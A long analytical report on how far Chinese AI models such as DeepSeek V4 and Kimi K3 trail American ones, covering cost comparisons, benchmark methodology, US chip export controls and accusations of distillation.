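The result depends on Amodei's guess that costs fall fourfold a year. In 2020 his team at OpenAI estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. With that number, the expected saving is about 3.4-fold, and V3 looks clearly ahead of the trend. Amodei thinks progress has sped up since then, and the older estimate leaves out improvements in hardware. He also points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of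 the price. That is roughly a sixfold fall in price per year. It supports his guess but doesn't prove it, because prices include profit margins.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter chip controls, so he had reasons to play down V3. But he praised its engineering and thought it deserved far more attention than R1.

### What customers pay

Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, less than a third of the $50 Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5. But Liu reported that the bank Nomura, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis, estimated K3's average cost per task at about $0.94, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

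Both figures can be right, because a customer's bill depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price of each, and it includes the tokens a reasoning model uses to work out its answer. If one model costs $15 per million tokens and uses 60,000 tokens to finish a task, while another costs $50 per million and uses 18,000, the task costs $0.90 with either. K3 does seem to need more reasoning than American models to reach an answer, according to the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* However, Nomura compared K3 with Sol, so K3 may still be much cheaper per task than Fable 5.

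The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has made similar comparisons for DeepSeek. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, compared V4's cost with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, on tasks both could solve. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI used a price of $3.48 per million output tokens for V4. By July DeepSeek was charging a quarter of that, so V4 would now do better in the comparison.

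DeepSeek did less well in CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

Many customers don't need a frontier model, so the comparison with Fable 5 or Sol matters less to them. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, said cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

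### How far behind was DeepSeek V4?

CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The main reason for the difference is the choice of tests. CAISI gave V4 nine benchmarks in five fields and had committed to its selection in advance. Six of the results show the pattern:

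| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
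| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in the first three rows and fell far behind in the last three, which DeepSeek did not include in its own report. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so developers cannot easily tune their models to them. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond result, which suggests that the two organisations disagreed about what to measure rather than about V4's scores.

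To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The method can distinguish a model that solved many easy tasks from one that solved fewer but harder ones. CAISI plotted the abilities of the best American and Chinese models against their release dates and measured the time gap between the two trends. V4's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

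CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so the ratio of their odds is

10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

The fourteenfold lead is in GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task, not in the number of tasks it solves. On a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. If V4's chance is already 90%, GPT-5.5's is about 99%, and an ordinary user might never notice the difference. If V4's chance is only 10%, GPT-5.5's is about 61%. The lead therefore matters most on tasks that are hard for V4 but that GPT-5.5 can solve.

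There are good reasons to question CAISI's result. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its duties include advancing American leadership in AI. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Outsiders cannot rerun CAISI's private tests, and it published the eight-month estimate before a full account of its method.

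The result also depends on how CAISI weighted its tests, and another reasonable weighting would have produced a different gap. CAISI gave each of its five fields equal weight, but V4 took only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning. V4 did badly on both, and together they counted for about two-fifths of its result, while three mathematics tests shared one-fifth.

But CAISI also called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and found it good value, so it was not simply looking for faults. It had found a similar pattern when it tested Moonshot's K2 Thinking in late 2025. That model slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition but solved only 40% of the tasks in the hacking benchmark Cybench, compared with about 74% for GPT-5.

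Independent data give some support for a gap of this size. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks with a related method in its Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen months. For early 2026, however, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed ones on average. That comparison is between open and closed models, not countries, but V4 is open-weight and CAISI's estimate of its lag is twice as large.

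### Was Kimi K3 only weeks behind?

*Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had narrowed China's AI gap with the US to "a matter of weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

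Moonshot's own results support this view. On the 35 benchmarks the company published, K3 beat Anthropic's seven-week-old Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Fable 5, then about five weeks old, on only 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks done with software tools), and scaling01 found no cybersecurity or serious mathematics tests among them.

The blogger calculated K3's lag on two broader indexes, and the results differ enough that someone could honestly describe the model as either weeks or months behind. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives a lot of weight to agent work and short programming tasks, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, partly because it did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Epoch figure uses preliminary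 results from a handful of benchmarks, so it could easily change.

These figures measure how long ago American models reached K3's level. Another measure is how long Chinese developers will need to reach the current American level. In July scaling01 projected that they would match Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April 2026. The forecast assumes that past trends continue, but it includes a model that most of the public could not use and that launch-day comparisons often left out.

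A week after K3's launch, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

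In a second test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result was running any code the attacker likes on the target's machine. K3 did not achieve this with any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so with 20 on average.

This is strong evidence against parity, but only in hacking. V4 had also trailed badly in that field, so K3's average gap across all fields is probably smaller than its gap in hacking. K3's overall cyber score is based only on the 41 browser flaws, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do, and the simulated network had no defenders. The assessment gives no estimate of the lag in months.

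In May, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios noted that K3 appeared ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, and took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But most of those benchmarks didn't test hacking, where the American models still had a clear lead.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

Newer headlines often give the gap as a percentage. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a record low of around 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, which had put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

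A percentage gap cannot be converted into months, and its size depends on how hard the tests are. V4 scored six percentage points below GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond but 34 points below it on PortBench. Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% in March 2026, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence reported 9%. So a fall to 3% on Bloomberg's measure probably shows real progress, but the number alone is a poor measure of how far behind China is.

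China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and was now only two to three months behind. His estimate of the earlier gap makes DeepSeek look like a sharper turning point than Epoch's data suggest, since the gap in those data never exceeded 14 months after 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a Mozilla report that put the lag for open-weight models at four months.

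The newest figure, from 27 November, is less favourable to China. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months", though this is a forecast, whereas Mozilla's figure is a measurement. A day earlier, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed people who said that Z.ai was late with its next flagship model and that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. Such delays would widen the gap if American companies keep their current pace, even if each Chinese model were as good as planned.

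None of these numbers can settle the argument between Sacks and Abiri about slowing down. In their 1 December post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that policymakers should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress may depend on American models and chips, so an American slowdown could also slow China somewhat.

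### Did spending on AI fall?

The investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 feared that cheap models would reduce the need for chips and data centres. But Liu reported that technology companies invested even more heavily in AI hardware once the shock had passed. Marcus cited a forecast of $1 trillion in spending for 2027.

Rampell had predicted something like this with his comparison to Watt's steam engine. Sunil Tirumalai, a strategist at UBS, said more exactly that if a new model halves the computing needed for each task, total demand for computing still rises as long as people give AI more than twice as many tasks. He compared this to mobile networks, which made data much cheaper to send and so encouraged people to stream video and play games on their phones.

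Amodei also said that when a company finds a way to train the same model for half the money, it usually keeps its budget and trains a better model, because a better model is worth much more. He therefore called the 17% fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

Neither effect is guaranteed, since demand would fall if people ran out of useful tasks for AI or if better models stopped being worth the extra cost. The rise in spending also doesn't prove that DeepSeek caused it or that the investments will pay off. But K3 offered a small example of Tirumalai's point. Moonshot had advertised large gains in efficiency, and within days of the launch it was hurrying to bring more chips online to meet demand.

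## Do the releases show that export controls failed?

DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. The H800 kept the processing power of Nvidia's leading chip, the H100, but had slower connections. Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023, when the Commerce Department rewrote the rule so that slower connections no longer exempted a powerful chip. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim write in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that the department noticed its mistake within a month but took a year to correct it. They say the H800 matched the H100's performance, which makes V3 poor evidence of how Chinese companies cope without good chips.

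### How the chip rules changed

Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, was much weaker for training but had fast memory, so it was good at running finished models. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January by the Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, went further. Officials had normally refused licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, but would now consider each application on its merits. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory, so the United States was now willing to consider allowing sales of a better chip than the H100, which it had banned in 2022.

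The rule capped shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers and required an independent American laboratory to test each shipment. Sending the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still could not be exported to China.

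Access tightened again in November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping China its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of these chips in its latest quarter. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt or say whether it would be permanent, as The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted.

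The same week, BIS moved to restrict Chinese companies' rental of advanced Nvidia chips abroad. Until then, companies that could not legally buy the chips could still rent time on them, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on.

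A Chinese company training a model in mid-2026 could use H800s bought before they were banned, H20s, newly licensed H200s, chips rented abroad, smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones. No Chinese model released so far was developed under a strict embargo.

### Did scarcity help Chinese companies?

Two days after the market panic of January 2025, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. DeepSeek's engineers could not solve problems by adding more chips, as American companies could, so they looked for ways to use computing power more efficiently. Villasenor expected China to eventually make its own leading chips and combine them with these better methods. He also pointed to the black market in restricted chips and to renting computing power abroad as ways around the controls.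 He thought the United States should try to advance faster than China through investment and light regulation instead of trying to slow China down.

LongCat 2.0, which the Chinese food delivery company Meituan released in June 2026, is a more direct example than V3. Meituan said it had trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Gordon that this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022". Z.ai runs a data centre that contains only Chinese chips, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, cited such developments to argue that shutting China out pushes it to build its own technology. Huang wanted to sell chips to China, but many people with no such interest make the same argument.

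LongCat shows that a Chinese company can train a very large model without Nvidia chips. The export controls may not have caused this, since Beijing was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022. Chinese chips also don't always come from Chinese factories. Lin and Heim cite reports that TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip components for Huawei, and say that Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before the United States banned its export in December 2024. Some of China's progress in chips may therefore come from gaps in the rules that have since been closed.

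Lin and Heim also answer Villasenor's main point. Over twelve years, they write, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. That is 18 halvings:

2¹⁸ ≈ 262,000

Researchers had been finding large savings for a decade before the controls began, many of them at companies with plenty of chips. Lin and Heim argue that if scarcity were an advantage overall, small start-ups would lead the field. Scarcity could still lead to particular inventions. Anika Somaia, a Google DeepMind employee quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, says Moonshot built Mooncake, its in-house software for making better use of its chips, because it had too few of them. But a company short of chips can also try fewer ideas, and the inventions it misses as a result can't be observed.

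### The case that chips still matter

Amodei argued that export controls could still determine whether China builds the most important AI systems, even though they had not stopped DeepSeek's V3. By one estimate, the company's reported 50,000 chips were a mix of H800s bought before the ban, H20s that were still legal, and H100s that must have been smuggled. Amodei wrote that the controls were never meant to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, he wrote, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

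In the newsletter ChinaTalk the same month, Heim and Huang gave several reasons why the effects would come late. Serious restrictions had begun only in October 2023, and Chinese companies were still using data centres filled earlier. The real test of the controls would come when the companies had to expand or replace those centres. A shortage would also do more harm to an industry than to a single training run. AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing power to run models for users, and they use some of it to generate data for training the next model. A company might gather enough chips to train one strong model but not enough to serve millions of customers.

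Heim and Huang also explain why a more efficient training method may not help the side with fewer chips catch up. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed for any result. A company with 2,000 chips can now do what used to take 4,000, which Heim and Huang call the "access effect". But a company with 200,000 chips can use the same method to do what used to take 400,000, which they call the "performance effect". The larger company still has a hundred times as much computing power. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. However, a hundredfold advantage in chips produces a much smaller advantage in ability. In Amodei's illustration, each tenfold increase in spending raises the share of coding tasks a model solves by 20 percentage points, so a hundredfold increase would add 40.

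Supporters of controls often quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said before R1 came out: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." This is good evidence that the controls made DeepSeek's work harder, though Liang also had an interest in getting them lifted. Another of his remarks is more awkward for Villasenor. Liang estimated that weaker methods meant DeepSeek needed twice the computing power for the same result, and that less efficient use of data doubled the requirement again:

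2 × 2 = 4

Heim and Huang present Liang's remark as a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. But Liang was describing how much computing DeepSeek needed, not how many chips it had. By his account, scarcity had not yet made DeepSeek more efficient than its foreign competitors.

### What would count as failure?

The two sides often judge the controls against different goals. BIS said the 2023 rules would limit Beijing's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage", according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The November 2026 rule aims more broadly to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models at all. If Moonshot trained K3 on American chips, the model would be strong evidence that the controls failed to meet the second goal. It would be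 little evidence about the first, because a start-up's benchmark scores don't measure an army's access to chips. Amodei set a third goal, keeping democracies ahead, and by that standard the controls have not failed as long as the best models are American.

Whether the controls failed also depends on what China would have built without them. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the first rules appeared. By July 2026 many people were measuring it in weeks. A lead can shrink under controls and still be larger than it would have been without them. Followers usually catch up faster than leaders advance because they can copy what already works. Nobody can observe what China would have built with free access to Nvidia's best chips, so both sides of the debate have to estimate it.

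People hear about the best release from a dozen or so Chinese developers. That release shows what the most successful of them could do with its chips, but it reveals little about how many other projects in the industry had to stop or shrink.

These gaps in the evidence let each side explain almost any release in its own favor. If a Chinese model is strong, a critic of the controls can treat it as proof that chip shortages push developers to be more inventive, while a supporter can say that it would have been stronger with more chips, or that its developer exploited a loophole. If the model is weak, the supporter can credit the controls, and the critic can ask people to wait for Chinese chips to improve.

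To test their views, both sides would have to state their predictions in advance. If scarcity helps Chinese companies, they should keep closing the gap as their older chips wear out, and should need less computing power than American companies for the same result. Relaxing the controls should bring them little benefit. If the controls work, the gap should widen as American companies build bigger data centres. Chinese companies should run short of capacity when their models become popular, and should make their largest gains when they obtain more or better chips.

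### Kimi K3 as a test

About a week before K3's release, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The forecast was literally correct, since K3 still trailed the best American models, but K3 came much closer than most readers of the forecast would have expected. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, then said that Moonshot's small, talented team had made up for a lot of its shortage of computing power. He added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, which he said made part of the restrictions pointless.

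The gap also narrowed when supporters of controls had reason to expect it to widen. K3 came out 33 months after the October 2023 rules, so the time lag that Heim and Huang described is a weaker defense of the controls than it was in January 2025. It still has some force, because the United States had loosened the rules in the meantime and left the rental route open.

K3's size is evidence for the opposite view. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is nearly three times as large as K2. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that its practical performance may be about what one would expect from a Kimi model of that size, and that its preliminary score on Epoch's index is exactly on the existing Chinese trend. Larger models usually take more computing to train and run, so if size explains much of K3's improvement, that progress came from using more computing, which the controls are supposed to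 limit. Moonshot also advertised large gains in efficiency, so the improvement probably had both causes.

The prediction about capacity was the most accurate. Within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch, demand had pushed Moonshot's computing cluster close to its limit, and the company suspended new consumer subscriptions, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). "Our GPUs are feeling it," Moonshot wrote in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*. Heim and Huang had expected this of a company that can train a strong model but lacks the chips to serve it. The evidence is modest, though, because Moonshot has only about 300 employees, and any small company might misjudge demand for a sudden hit. Heim and Huang also mention that surges in use had disrupted other AI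 companies with more chips.

Publishing the weights also lets Moonshot get around part of the shortage. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that other companies can run K3 on their own hardware, which makes their computing power an advantage for Moonshot. Dean Ball thinks China allows such strong models to be released openly partly because it lacks chips for serving customers, though he gives much more weight to what he sees as Beijing's failure to take AI risks seriously. If he is right about the chips, the controls helped cause the cheap, downloadable releases that alarmed Americans.

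### Banned chips and copied answers

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made two accusations that, if true, would change what K3 shows about export controls. The first was that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. The GB300 is one of the banned Blackwell chips. Kratsios published no evidence, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

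Kratsios said this conduct broke the export rules, but the law treats acquiring servers and accessing them differently. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS has required a licence since November 2023 to send such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company receives them elsewhere. BIS did not close the gap for renting time on someone else's chips until November 2026, so that part of Moonshot's alleged conduct may have been legal. If the accusation is true, K3 shows that the controls were easy to get around. It also shows that Moonshot wanted the banned chips enough to look for them in Thailand, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity was good for the company.

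The second accusation was distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," Kratsios wrote, in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He said Moonshot had a sophisticated internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Distillation matters to the debate on chips because the company doing it benefits from computing power that someone else paid for. If K3 depended heavily on distillation, it is weaker evidence of what Moonshot could do with its own chips.

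In February Anthropic had already said that three Chinese companies used fake accounts to send Claude more than 16 million queries. It attributed about 150,000 to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and nearly 13 million to MiniMax, according to Ynetnews' *Anthropic claims Chinese firms copied Claude model used by Pentagon*. In an April memorandum, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the memorandum as a new round of technology controls under another name.

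China's commerce ministry responded to the July accusation by flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but it also argued that distillation is common practice in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The second claim sounds like a defence of what the ministry denied, although both could be true if distillation is common but these companies did not distil these particular models.

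The query counts do not show how much distillation helped. MiniMax supposedly sent almost four times as many queries as Moonshot, yet Moonshot made the model that caused the alarm. Moonshot could probably have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of K3's training, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot presented K3. The main stage of V3's training, by comparison, took almost two months. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain K3's results. Thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly played a part but accounts for far less than the whole of K3.

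### Chips and distillation in autumn 2026

Assessments from late 2026 still treat access to American chips and models as important. Ahmed attributes the expected widening of the gap to export controls, still-maturing Chinese chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation. Unnamed sources in The Business Times likewise tied slower releases from Moonshot to the loss of computing power abroad. If that access made little difference, losing it should not slow Moonshot much. But these are forecasts, and they came within two weeks of the new BIS rule.

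The rule gives companies with chip sales under way 90 days to obtain licences, so it will not take full effect until about mid-February 2027. By then Chinese companies may have lost, within a few months, the ability to buy from Nvidia, rent chips and easily obtain American models' answers. If their next models disappoint, it will be hard to say which loss was responsible. A strong release would be easier to interpret, because if a Chinese company matched the best American models using only Chinese chips and no distillation, supporters of the controls could no longer attribute its success to a loophole.
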